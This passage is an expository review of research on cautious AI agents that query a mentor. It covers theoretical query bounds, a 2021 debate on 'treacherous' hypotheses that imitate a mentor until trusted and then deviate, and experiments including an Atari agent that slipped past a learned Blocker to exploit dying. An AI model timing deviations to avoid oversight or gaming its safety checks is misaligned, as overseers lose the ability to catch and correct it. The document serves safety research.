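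*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) examines a mixture of the two cases. Some inputs come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary may insert any number of others. The learner doesn't know which are which. It can abstain, and an abstention counts against it only if the input came from the distribution. The adversary cannot mislabel inputs.

One lower bound with explicit constants holds for a class of VC dimension one. For any learner, any horizon T and any α from 0 to 1, some adversary forces an average of at least T^α/32 mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 abstentions on genuine inputs. Over a million decisions, setting α to one half gives an average of at least 31 mistakes or 500 abstentions on genuine inputs. Setting α to 0 shows that a learner averaging less than one mistake per 32 such runs must, in the worst case, abstain on an average of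 at least 500,000 genuine inputs per run.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, close most of the gap between the upper and lower bounds. For any class of finite VC dimension d, their method makes on the order of T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) needless abstentions. They prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor for every class of that dimension. Both results assume that the adversary fixes the inserted inputs in advance.

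If the agent knows the distribution of genuine inputs, the bound for VC dimension one and a million decisions falls to 48 mistakes and an average of at most two needless abstentions. The higher bound therefore comes from not knowing what genuine inputs look like when someone else can imitate them.

In a workplace, a query takes the mentor's time whether or not an adversary planted the input, so the total number of queries can only be higher than these lower bounds. But most workplaces don't have an adversary with unlimited access to the agent's inputs. Assuming one is more plausible for an assistant that reads email from strangers.

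### Averaging hypotheses or trusting the best one

As in the imitator's proof, a Bayesian learner's total error depends on how it uses its hypotheses. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the error grows with ln(1/w) when the learner averages all its hypotheses, and can grow with 1/w when it relies only on the most credible one.

The reason is easiest to see when every hypothesis makes definite predictions. Suppose the learner predicts by a vote of the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Each time the vote is wrong, hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight drop out. The truth never drops out, so the remaining weight cannot fall below the truth's prior weight w, and the vote is wrong at most log₂(1/w) times. A learner that instead follows only its top hypothesis may eliminate just that one with each mistake. If the truth has prior weight 1/N, as many as N − 1 hypotheses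 may be ahead of it, and if each fails at a different step, the learner makes N − 1 mistakes.

If a cautious agent followed the majority vote of its hypotheses, it would make at most 100 mistakes when the true hypothesis has weight w = 2^−100. That is few given the number of hypotheses, but in a world with traps, a single mistake could be fatal. Even a large majority can be wrong while the truth has little weight, so the agent has to ask even when only a small minority disagrees. If the majority turns out to be right, the query eliminates only that minority. The number of queries can therefore grow with 1/w, rather than with log(1/w) as the number of mistakes does under voting.

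### Why very rich classes allow no timetable

The problem is even worse if the class contains every computable hypothesis. The total error of the average stays finite, at around ln(1/w), but the error need not shrink at any computable rate.

For example, one hypothesis is that everything continues as before until a certain computer program stops running, and then everything changes. This takes only slightly longer to describe than the program itself, and some short programs run for a very long time before they stop. Among Turing machines (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with two symbols and five states, the one that runs longest before stopping takes 47,176,870 steps. At one step per minute during working hours, it would run for nearly 400 years. With six states, the number of steps is too large to write out in ordinary notation.

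The longest finite running time among n-bit programs grows faster than every computable function of n. If a computable function gave an upper bound on it, we could tell whether any program ever stops by running it for that many steps, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell this for every program.

Now suppose that nothing ever changes, and that the learner's prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit. Just before the longest-running n-bit program stops, the hypothesis that everything is about to change still has weight at least 2^−(n+c), for some constant c. It has agreed with every observation so far, so no evidence has reduced its weight relative to the true hypothesis. The learner's prediction at that step is therefore wrong by at least about 2^−(n+c). If the error shrank at a computable rate, we could calculate a step after which it was always smaller than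 this. For large n, the program would still be running at that step, which is a contradiction.

An agent that asks whenever a hypothesis with a weight above 2^−100 disagrees will therefore ask only a finite number of times, but no general formula gives the date of the last query from such a threshold. This is why theorems that cover all computable environments tend not to give dates. The lack of a date limits usefulness less than it may seem, since a query due in a trillion years does not burden the operator. Usefulness depends on how many of these hypotheses predict a change within the agent's working life.

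### Many regions that teach nothing about each other

The impossibility theorem by Plaut and colleagues concerns a different kind of richness. They prove that if an agent's number of queries is sublinear in the horizon T, its worst-case regret goes to 1 as T grows. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, so in the worst case, when T is large, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it.

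The proof divides the range of possible inputs, from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in any other, so in sections where it hasn't queried, it has to guess and is wrong about half the time.

Local generalization, the assumption that advice carries over to similar inputs, limits how dangerous a wrong guess can be. Both actions are equally safe at the border between two sections, and the danger of the wrong one can rise only gradually towards the middle, so mistakes are less dangerous in narrower sections. With T sections, even an agent that was wrong every time would have a fair chance of avoiding catastrophe, but with too few, the agent could ask about all of them. Plaut and colleagues choose a number of sections in between, which is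 always possible if the number of queries is sublinear.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 queries in a million decisions, and danger can rise by at most 1 per unit of distance. With 20,000 sections, the agent never asks about at least half of them, so it guesses on about 500,000 decisions and is wrong on about 250,000. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 80,000, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4% (e^−3.1). With 1,000 queries and 2,000 sections, the chance is about 3 in 10^14.

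The theorem holds even if the inputs are random and the agent knows all of them in advance. But it requires that the number of sections can grow with the horizon, which in learning-theory terms means that the mentor's policy comes from a class of infinite VC dimension. If there were only 500 sections however long the agent worked, it could ask once in each and then stop asking.

The parcels are a useful comparison. There are 2^20,000 ways to assign safe actions to 20,000 sections, and the agent could identify the right one with only 20,000 queries. The number of queries is logarithmic in the number of hypotheses, which is as good as anyone could hope for, but there are so many hypotheses that even the logarithm is too large. Whether real work resembles this is an empirical question. A job with thousands of unrelated special cases comes fairly close, although a human newcomer would have to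 ask about them too.

### Hypotheses that wait for the right moment

The most direct argument about whether such worst cases matter for AI took place in February 2021, in the comments on Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which presented the imitator described earlier. The inner alignment problem is the risk that a learning process selects a model that does well in training but has aims of its own. For example, one hypothesis about a mentor could be a program that simulates a reasoner with its own goals. That reasoner could predict the mentor perfectly until it was trusted, then make one false prediction that served its goals. The participants called such hypotheses treacherous or malign.

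Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered a hard case similar to the earlier one in which 999 rival hypotheses each differ from the truth at a different step. He added one more decision, on which all the rivals would lead to the same catastrophic action. On every decision, exactly one hypothesis then differs from the rest. The agent can't tell whether that hypothesis is a rival or the truth, so it seems to have to ask every time.

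Cohen agreed that no method could avoid a factor of 1/w in this case. So one of the four factors of 1/w in the imitator's bound is unavoidable without further assumptions, and the other three may be due to the proof. With the travel agency's half a million hypotheses, one factor is about 5 × 10^5, and all four multiplied together are about 8 × 10^22.

Even a single factor of 1/w requires too many queries if w, the prior weight of the correct model, is tiny. Christiano estimated that a correct model of a human probably has a prior weight below 2^−(10^14). Pre-training could raise this weight, but only until the remaining rival models predict as well as the correct one. After that, the number of queries depends on the combined weight of the treacherous models divided by the weight of the correct one. Christiano gave a significant probability to this ratio being 2^100 or more. At one query a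 minute during working hours, 2^100 queries would take about 10^25 years.

### Do the wrong models fail together?

Cohen called the hard case "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world. If an agent's first observation were a paragraph of text, presumably at least half of the wrong models that start with more weight than the true one would fail to predict it. As long as each observation eliminates a fixed share of these wrong models, the cost grows with the logarithm of 1/w, as it does for a vote. Cohen was not convinced that observations would ever stop eliminating wrong models at this rate.

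Christiano accepted that the cost would be logarithmic for a while. But he replied that the theorem then helps little, because the operator is relying on a separate claim about how wrong models behave, which would need its own proof. Cohen agreed, and suspected that the claim might be hard to state as anything but an assumption.

The logarithm is also large for Christiano's starting weight. If each query only halved the rivals' weight, the agent would need 10^14 queries, or more than 800 million years of work. A paragraph of text can eliminate far more than half, so a large body of recorded behaviour might replace most of these queries without taking up the mentor's time.

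The main disagreement was about the treacherous models that survive this phase. Cohen argued that many of them would fail at the same moments, because they have much more to gain from some decisions than from others. A single query at such a moment would eliminate every model set to fail then. The treacherous models would do better as a group if they spread out their failures until the mentor tired of answering queries, but no individual model gains by failing at a worse moment to help the others.

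Christiano answered that a competent treacherous model would avoid any moment when the agent was likely to ask. If so many models chose the best moment that the agent was nearly certain to ask, a model would do better at a less crowded moment. Suppose there are a billion such models and the agent is willing to ask a billion times. The agent should then expect to lose at least as much as it would at the billionth-best opportunity, since otherwise one of the models has missed a chance.

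Cohen objected that the agent doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous. It compares the models' predictions before it acts, so a deviation by any sufficiently credible model triggers a query, however well timed the deviation is. If the truth stays among the models that the agent consults, treachery can waste the mentor's time but can't succeed. This reply is strong on safety but weaker on usefulness, because models may still deviate separately even when deviating together has no benefit, and each separate deviation triggers a query.

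Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, suggested that treacherous models might instead all wait until the true model had dropped out of the consulted set. Cohen replied that a low enough threshold keeps the true model in the set. But a lower threshold also admits more rival models, and Cohen acknowledged that it was still an open question how long such an agent would take to stop asking frequently.

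### Are treacherous models simpler than the truth?

The participants also disagreed about the ratio. Cohen's best guess was that a treacherous model needs a longer description than a correct one, because it has to compute both what the mentor would do and when to deviate. The part that computes what the mentor would do should therefore be simpler than the whole model.

Christiano pointed out that part of a program can be longer than the program itself, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it, as when a computer unpacks a compressed file. A treacherous reasoner might find a compact way to reconstruct a model of the mentor like this. If the models are a trillion bits long, a 100-bit difference is only one ten-billionth of the total, and it would be surprising if the two descriptions were closer in length than that.

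Cohen observed that a single treacherous model is not a problem, even if it has 2^100 times the weight of the true model, because one query at the moment it deviates is enough to eliminate it. Christiano replied that if a treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there must be around 2^100 treacherous models that are also shorter, because one can add arbitrary bits to the first. Cohen conceded this. However, models that differ only in meaningless bits would all deviate at the same time, so a single query would eliminate them together. The number of queries can grow only if the extra bits change when the models deviate.

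### Kosoy's sketch and what it assumes

Kosoy proposed a way to keep the logarithmic bound for ordinary wrong models and accept a larger one only for malign models. In the sketch, there are two actions, 0 and 1, and each hypothesis makes definite predictions. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, so the agent starts by discarding every hypothesis with a smaller weight. The malign hypotheses have a combined weight of at most ε.

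For each decision, the agent separately adds up the weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. If one side leads by more than ε, or the other side has no support, the agent takes the leading action. Otherwise it asks. A lead of more than ε means the same side would still win if all the malign hypotheses were removed.

While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the agent asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each query eliminates about half of the weight. This takes about log(1/ε) queries. After that, each query eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ, and there can be only about ε/δ of these left. The total is roughly

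log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If δ is one in a million and ε is one in a thousand, that is about 10 queries plus another 1,000. An agent that asks about every disagreement could make up to a million.

This is consistent with the lower bound for learners that are never wrong. Kosoy assumes that any prediction from a set of hypotheses is safe if none of them is malign, so the agent can make innocent mistakes. In the parcel example, a majority of innocent hypotheses would predict that the bomb is harmless. Kosoy considered this assumption plausible but wanted a formal justification for it. The sketch also limits only the number of queries and does not establish the quality of the agent's work between them.

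Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the number of queries for mentors who always do the same thing in the same situation. For mentors who act partly at random, Christiano expected the second term to become ε²/δ², because a treacherous model could then shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one glaring error. A ratio of 1,000 would then require up to a million queries. Christiano also worried that efficient learning methods tend to run one hypothesis at a time, so comparing many could multiply the amount of computation by ε/δ. Another worry was that many cautious systems might all stop to ask at the same moment.

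Kosoy first argued that a very large ratio would mean we were probably living in a simulation anyway, but later withdrew this argument and suggested changing the prior so that simulation hypotheses no longer have an unfair advantage in simplicity. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in such a prior, while Kosoy thought most flaws would affect malign and correct hypotheses alike.

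A ratio far below 2^100 can still make an agent useless. Over a million decisions, an agent with a break-even rate of one in six breaks even at about 167,000 queries. Leaving out constants, Kosoy's formula stays below this number if ε/δ is less than about 2^17, and Christiano's version for partly random mentors does so only if the ratio is below about 400, or a little under 2^9. On a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, the correct model can therefore be at most about 9 to 17 bits more complex than its treacherous rivals taken together, unless those rivals tend to fail at the same moments. Cohen guessed that the difference was within that margin, Christiano feared that it was far outside it, and neither had a way to measure it.

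## Experiments with simulated mentors

The travel-agency imitator asked far fewer questions than its proven upper limit, but its programmers had given it a list of possible models of the mentor that included the true one, which most jobs do not provide. Researchers have also tested cautious agents on grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms, with a computer program as the mentor. These experiments measure how often an agent asks for help and what it gains by asking. In most of them, the agent does not learn from the answers, so its need for help does not decrease over time.

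### A pessimistic agent that a computer can run

Cohen and Hutter's agent needs too much computation to run except in very simple environments. In 2021, Jamie Bernardi, David Reber, Magdalena Wache, Peter Barnett and Max Clarke built one that needs less. They did this at AI Safety Camp, a programme where volunteers try safety research, and were advised by Michael Cohen. They started from Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. Their version, Distributional Q-Learning, keeps a distribution over each estimate and uses a low quantile of it to choose actions. For example, the 5% quantile is the value that the agent estimates it has a 95% chance of exceeding.

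The choice of quantile affects how long the agent takes to learn. Suppose a familiar action succeeds 60% of the time, a new action always succeeds, and the agent starts out treating every success rate for the new action as equally likely. If it acts on the 5% quantile, it prefers the new action after seeing five successes. It needs nine successes with the 1% quantile and 13 with the 0.1% quantile, so making the quantile fifty times lower adds only eight observations. But the mentor has to provide these successes, because the agent won't try the new action until it has seen enough of them.

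The team tested its agent in a small grid with random rewards and movements. Cliffs surrounded the grid, and stepping over the edge meant zero reward forever. The mentor moved at random but never over the edge. The agent eventually stopped asking, earned more than the mentor and never fell off. This result is qualitatively consistent with the theorems, but the team's summary gives no figures for the quantiles, steps or queries, so it doesn't show how long the agent took to become useful.

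The test was also easy. A mentor that wanders at random is not hard to beat, and the simpler agent's table of estimates for a small grid can't represent hypotheses such as "all reward stops at step n", which kept the theoretical agent asking for centuries in the earlier example. Leaving out such hypotheses spares the simpler agent those queries, but it also means the safety theorem doesn't apply to it.

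Some of the team planned to continue with cartpole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The positions of the cart and pole vary continuously, so a table no longer works, and the team turned to a type of neural network to approximate the quantile. This work was unfinished when the camp ended. The team's code page, *Pessimistic Agents* by j-bernardi, lists "eventually stopping querying the mentor" among the guarantees of such agents, which is a stronger claim than Cohen and Hutter proved about the query probability.

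### Asking after the mistake

Another team at the same camp studied goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, the agent's task is to reach a coin, which during training lies at the far right of each level. When the team moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help could reduce this failure.

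Trinh and colleagues trained one agent on the usual levels and another, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the mentor chose the next action whenever the agent's uncertainty crossed a threshold. They tried five measures of uncertainty based on the agent's own action probabilities, such as whether even its most probable action had a low probability. With all five, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked for help very rarely.

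However, the agent mostly asked at the wrong time. It usually passed the coin without asking, reached the right-hand wall, and only then began to ask repeatedly. In an environment with traps, asking after the mistake would be useless. An agent that asked at random moments did significantly better at the same query rate. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because some random queries come early in a level. If an agent needs ten steps to pass the coin and asks at random on 10% of steps, it has a 65% chance of asking at least once on the way.

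They also tried an anomaly detector, a program that flags inputs unlike those in the training data. It did better than the measures based on action probabilities, but only about as well as asking at random. The coin covers few pixels, which may be why the detector gained little from the raw screen. The agent's internal representation apparently doesn't encode the coin at all, since running to the right was enough to earn the reward in training. Plaut and colleagues assume in their theorems that an agent can measure how far a new input is from familiar ones, but in CoinRun a standard detector did not do this well enough to beat random asking.

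Trinh and colleagues trained two asking rules directly on the test levels, which no agent could do in practice, to see how much room there was for improvement. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the mentor playing alone. The rule that took the screen as input asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. So the practical rules fell short mainly because they asked at the wrong moments, not because they asked too rarely.

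The agent in this experiment did not learn from the mentor's answers. Its query rate depended on the threshold, and a threshold set at the 10th percentile of the values seen in training led to queries on about 10% of steps. Nothing in the design would lower that rate as the agent went through more levels.

### Nineteen environments and no best rule

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale, testing 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. In each, a novice that had mastered one set of tasks faced harder or unfamiliar ones, alongside an expert it had never worked with. At every step, an asking rule determined which of the two acted.

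A method's score is the reward earned minus a penalty for each step the expert takes. The penalty is a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step, so an agent that always hands over control scores about zero at α = 1. At α = 0.4, it scores 60% of the expert's reward, which is worthwhile only if the novice would earn less alone. Danesh and colleagues combine the results for six values of α into one score, which makes methods easy to rank, but two methods with the same combined score may have very different query rates.

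No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a well-chosen probability, again beat more sophisticated methods in several of them.

The designer of such a rule has to choose its threshold before the agent encounters the expert or the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds in a simulation where the novice acted as the expert and a half-trained copy of it acted as the novice. As in CoinRun, the main weakness was the rule itself rather than the way its threshold was chosen. Choosing thresholds under the real test conditions made little difference in most environments, but replacing the simple threshold rules with neural networks trained on the test tasks substantially improved the results in ten of the 19.

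The gap between practical methods and ideal rules, which were trained on the test task, was widest for the robot arm. In a packing task, the best practical method scored 0.73 and the weakest ideal rule scored 0.83. In the other four arm tasks, the weakest ideal rule scored at least 20% higher than any practical method, and in one task 40% higher. Practical methods came close to the ideal in three environments. One was a maze with a lava pit that kills the agent, which is encouraging for anyone worried about traps. Danesh and colleagues attribute the good result there to a sharp difference between the novice's confidence in the open and its uncertainty at the edge of the pit.

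The asking rule here also stays fixed once testing begins. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent could train its rule on the job in a "lifelong" setting, and they leave open how well that would work as conditions change. Such an agent might approach the ideal rule, but the training would take some of the expert's time, and the benchmark does not measure how much.

### More and less pessimism

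Two experiments vary the degree of pessimism directly. The first is in *Learning to Be Cautious*, by Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021). An agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise. It can also choose a "help" action that always earns 0.25. After training on digits, it sees pictures of clothing or letters, and none of the answers it has learned make sense for them.

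The agent trains many neural networks to predict rewards. The networks agree about digits but often disagree about unfamiliar pictures. To choose a policy, the agent repeatedly draws N of these networks and improves its policy against the k that predict the lowest rewards for it. The lower k is relative to N, the more pessimistic the agent. With k = 1 and N = 20, the agent asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters, compared with about 2% and 1% for an agent without pessimism. The pessimistic agent asked for help on only 2% of new digits, so it still handled nearly all familiar pictures on its own.

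Those figures come from agents that considered one picture at a time. When the agent instead judged the worst case over the whole set of pictures, it queried on only 29% of clothing pictures at the same setting. A network that predicts low rewards for one picture may predict high rewards for others, so its low predictions are partly offset in the average. A designer therefore has to choose both the level of pessimism and what to take the worst case over.

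Agents also needed some experience before pessimism made them ask for help more often. After training on 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, more pessimistic agents did not ask more often, because they had not yet learned that help gave a steady reward. With 10% of the digits, the relation between pessimism and asking was even stronger than with all of them. A designer therefore can't assume that a pessimistic agent is most careful when it has the least experience.

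In a driving task, agents saw obstacles only in the ditch during training and then met them on the road. The more pessimistic agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. No mentor was involved, so the drawback of caution was that the agents covered less distance.

The help action gives a reward but doesn't reveal the right answer. In the 2025 journal version, Mohammedalamen and colleagues say they study how an agent behaves when it first meets something new, and do not let it adapt afterwards. The agent would treat the thousandth picture of a boot like the first, so its query rate depends on how much of its work is unfamiliar. If it asks for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 2% of the others, its query rate stays below a break-even rate of one in six as long as clothing makes up less than about 17% of the pictures.

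In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested guardrails, which block an agent's action if it seems too dangerous. The agent chooses among ten options whose average rewards depend on a hidden pattern of ten yes-or-no features, so there are 1,024 theories about the rewards. Rewards vary randomly, and any reward above a certain limit causes an explosion that ends the episode. The most rewarding options are therefore also the most dangerous. An option whose average reward is at the limit causes an explosion half the time, and one whose average is two units lower does so about 2% of the time.

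The most cautious guardrail chooses credible theories by the imitator's rule, in which a lower α includes more of them. It blocks an action if any chosen theory puts the probability of explosion above a threshold C. Bengio and colleagues compared it with a guardrail that averages all the theories and with an ideal one that knows the true theory. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting.

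With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, even when C was high, so there were few explosions but very little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the guardrail that simply averages, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. The ideal guardrail had almost no explosions when C was small, but even it failed often at C = 0.1, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of an explosion.

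The short episodes partly explain why strict caution did so badly. A guarantee that holds with 99% probability requires α below about 10^−5 here. A theory that is wrong about one feature mispredicts the average reward by one unit, and only for options that have the feature. The agent must use those options about 23 times before it drops such a theory, which takes roughly 46 steps if half the options have the feature, but each episode lasts only 25 steps. The experiment therefore covers only the first part of the learning period, when caution reduces reward the most, and gives little evidence about how the guardrail would do later.

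It also had no mentor, and the episode ended if the guardrail blocked every option. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem and suggest a mentor as one solution. Another approach is to be cautious only where the data are thin. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) adjust an agent's caution to the uncertainty of its danger estimates. They report about 40% fewer safety violations, with rewards that were competitive or higher. So cautious agents lose some reward by being cautious in the wrong places, and a designer can recover it without giving up safety.

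### Why a query rate falls

A falling query rate doesn't always mean the agent has learned. *EAPO* (2025) describes a method for training a model that can call on experts while it reasons. At training step s, an expert's answer reaches the model with probability 1/s, so at step 100 the model receives only one answer in a hundred. It may then call less often because it has absorbed the experts' knowledge, or because its calls are so rarely answered. A plot of calls against time looks the same in both cases.

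*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) is closer to the setting the theorists describe. A driving agent asks an expert for help when it is uncertain, and trains on the expert's actions along with its own. It should ask less as it becomes more confident. But after following the expert for a short run of actions, the agent must drive alone for a cooldown period. If it followed for 10 steps and then had to wait for 40, the expert could control at most 20% of the driving, however uncertain the agent was. This forced wait does no lasting harm in a simulator, but it could be fatal near a real trap.

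The same problem would affect an experiment with Ebtekar and Cohen's agent. Its random takeovers follow a preset schedule, so they would become rarer even if the agent learned nothing. Only the takeovers triggered by a low reward forecast would show whether it was learning.

The paper's theorem gives an explicit bound on the agent's shortfall against its best mentor, which an experiment could test. The shortfall at each decision is the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between what the mentor could earn from that position and what the agent will earn, and the theorem bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls. With one mentor, γ = 0.9, a prior weight of one in a thousand on the true environment, and a feared loss ten times the largest real reward, the bound for a million decisions is about 130 million, but the sum can never exceed one million because each term is at most 1. The bound becomes informative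 only after about 110 billion decisions, which would take some 900,000 years at one a minute during working hours.

Agents that learn from answers do much better in experiments than the proofs guarantee. The grid agent stopped querying its mentor during an experiment short enough for volunteers to run in a few months. But it was tested in a small environment, and its designers did not fit any of the proved rates to its queries.

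For richer inputs, the nearest comparison is between CoinRun and the bounds that rely on similar situations. An image takes thousands of numbers to describe. With even one thousand, and leaving out constants, the better of the two bounds by Plaut and colleagues allows queries on 99.3% of a million decisions. Under the ideal CoinRun rule that used the screen image, the agent queried the mentor on at most 11.4% of steps. This comparison favors the rule, because it had already been trained on the test levels with the mentor available throughout, and its query rate excludes that training.

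An agent can also be useful without its query rate vanishing. Suppose an agent asks on 10% of decisions forever, each decision it makes alone saves a minute, and each query takes five minutes. It saves an average of 24 seconds per decision from the first day. This agent fails by the standard of the limit theorems, but its operator would probably be satisfied, provided that it asked at the right moments.

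### What a free mentor hides

The time an agent saves depends on how much of a person's time each query takes, and a query to a simulated mentor takes none. If c is zero, the break-even query rate s/(s + c) is 100%, so an agent that asks on 99% of its decisions still saves time. Danesh and colleagues do count the expert's steps against the agent, but they count every step equally. They acknowledge that the real burden of asking an expert varies with time and context. A program can take over for a single frame of a video game and hand back control on the next, but a person who takes over for one step has to work out what is going on first.

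Programs can also attend far more episodes than people could. Danesh and colleagues score each asking rule on 1,600 episodes at each of six query costs, or 9,600 episodes in total. If a human had to attend each episode for one minute, scoring a single rule would take 160 hours, and the study evaluated more than 2,600 rules. They also chose not to use people as the standard for ideal asking, reasoning that it is hard for a person to tell exactly when an AI agent needs help.

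The mentor's consistency may matter most for the theorems. A simulated mentor follows one fixed policy, so it automatically satisfies one of their central assumptions. Zhang and Chaudhuri's result about a mentor who makes a single exception shows how important this assumption is. Simulated mentors also tend to be good at the tasks that confuse the agent, because researchers train them on those tasks. A real agent may meet a situation that is as new to its mentor as to the agent itself.

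Some researchers make their simulated experts worse on purpose. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) compares five ways of learning with an expert and tests how each performs when the expert is poorly tuned, has biased actions or receives noisy observations. Such an expert makes mistakes, but it still answers immediately, and the agent can query it without limit.

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) compares a simulated adviser with a real one. An agent without advice earned a total reward of about 700. With fully certain advice, it earned 9,900 when a program advised it on every state, and nearly as much, 9,768, when a person advised it on only a tenth of the states. When the uncertainty attached to the advice rose to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, these totals fell to 7,974 with the program and 6,121 with the person. With human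 advice on a twentieth of the states, the total fell from 8,051 to 2,135. But the experimenters set the uncertainty artificially for both advisers, so these figures don't show how a mentor's own doubts, or fatigue from answering questions, would affect the agent.

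## Experiments with human overseers: how much labour the learning period takes

A human mentor, unlike a simulated one, has to take time away from other work. In an early experiment, *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry, Stuhlmüller and Evans worked out how much of a person's time oversight takes. At first, a person checks every action a learning agent tries and blocks any that would cause a catastrophe. When the person blocks an action, they substitute a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions. Once it does well on examples it hasn't seen, the person stops watching and the Blocker takes over for good.

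### Four hours of watching Atari

Two of the researchers each acted as overseer while agents learned three Atari games, which were slowed down so a person could keep up. They chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. After about four and a half hours, the Blocker replaced the human overseer and the agent trained for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

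With oversight, agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without causing any catastrophes. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate deaths. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the agent repeat part of the first level, where points were easier to earn than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to recognize the danger, until its pursuer killed it. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

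Saunders and colleagues also found that the agent still needed a Blocker after it had learned from the penalties. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The attempts became rarer only when the researchers stopped further learning, which suggests that the network was forgetting dangers it no longer encountered. The Bayesian agents in the theorems never forget, so a proof that their queries become rare does not apply to an agent built from a neural network.

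### From hours to years

The labour in this scheme is the time per judgement multiplied by the number of judgements. The Blocker needs enough examples of catastrophes to learn from, so Saunders and colleagues write the total as

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to judge to find one such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Multiplying them gives 15,936 seconds of labour, or about 4.4 hours.

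The labour was this low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes very often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with an agent this careful would have required 110 days of continuous labelling. An agent that quickly learns to avoid danger can therefore increase the overseer's work.

Their other example is Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores many rooms and can fall off ledges. They estimate that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames. The table converts both examples into working years of 2,000 hours, using Saunders and colleagues' figure of 0.1 seconds for the shortest time in which a person can make a judgement.

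| Case | Time per judgement | Judgements | Labour | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, untrained agent | 0.8 s | 20,000 | 4.4 hours | 0.002 |
| Pong, careful agent | 0.8 s | 12 million | 2,700 hours | 1.3 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, fastest | 0.1 s | 100 million | 2,800 hours | 1.4 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, Pong's pace | 0.8 s | 100 million | 22,000 hours | 11 |

Saunders and colleagues concluded that their scheme would not scale to other Atari games, let alone richer environments. This conclusion applies to an overseer who has to watch everything. They suggest calling the person only when the agent nears something dangerous or unfamiliar, but point out that the rule for when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. The theorems about cautious agents are meant to supply such a rule.

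The labour is also needed only once. In Pong, the same Blocker worked for several other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. If each later decision saved a minute of human work, the time saved would equal 4.4 hours of oversight after about 270 decisions, and 22,000 hours after 1.3 million.

### Starting next to the danger

In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) kept the overseer's labour to between three and five hours on five simulated tasks in which a puck, a jointed arm or a four-legged robot has to avoid obstacles or boundaries. The overseer labelled only the obstacle itself as unsafe, which took about 0.1 seconds per judgement. To find enough examples, the researchers started some episodes close to the obstacle. They also hid the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent would not learn to stay away too soon.

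At that speed, a person can make 108,000 to 180,000 judgements in three to five hours. At Pong's pace, making them would have taken 24 to 40 hours. Much of the time saved therefore came from choosing dangers that a person can recognize at a glance.

Starting the agent near the obstacle assumes that the designer knows where the danger is, can put the agent next to it, and can accept a collision. All three hold in a simulator, where the episode restarts after a collision. The designer doesn't know where to start the agent if nobody has identified the trap. Xu and colleagues also suggest using old records that contain catastrophes, which avoids causing new ones but covers only known dangers.

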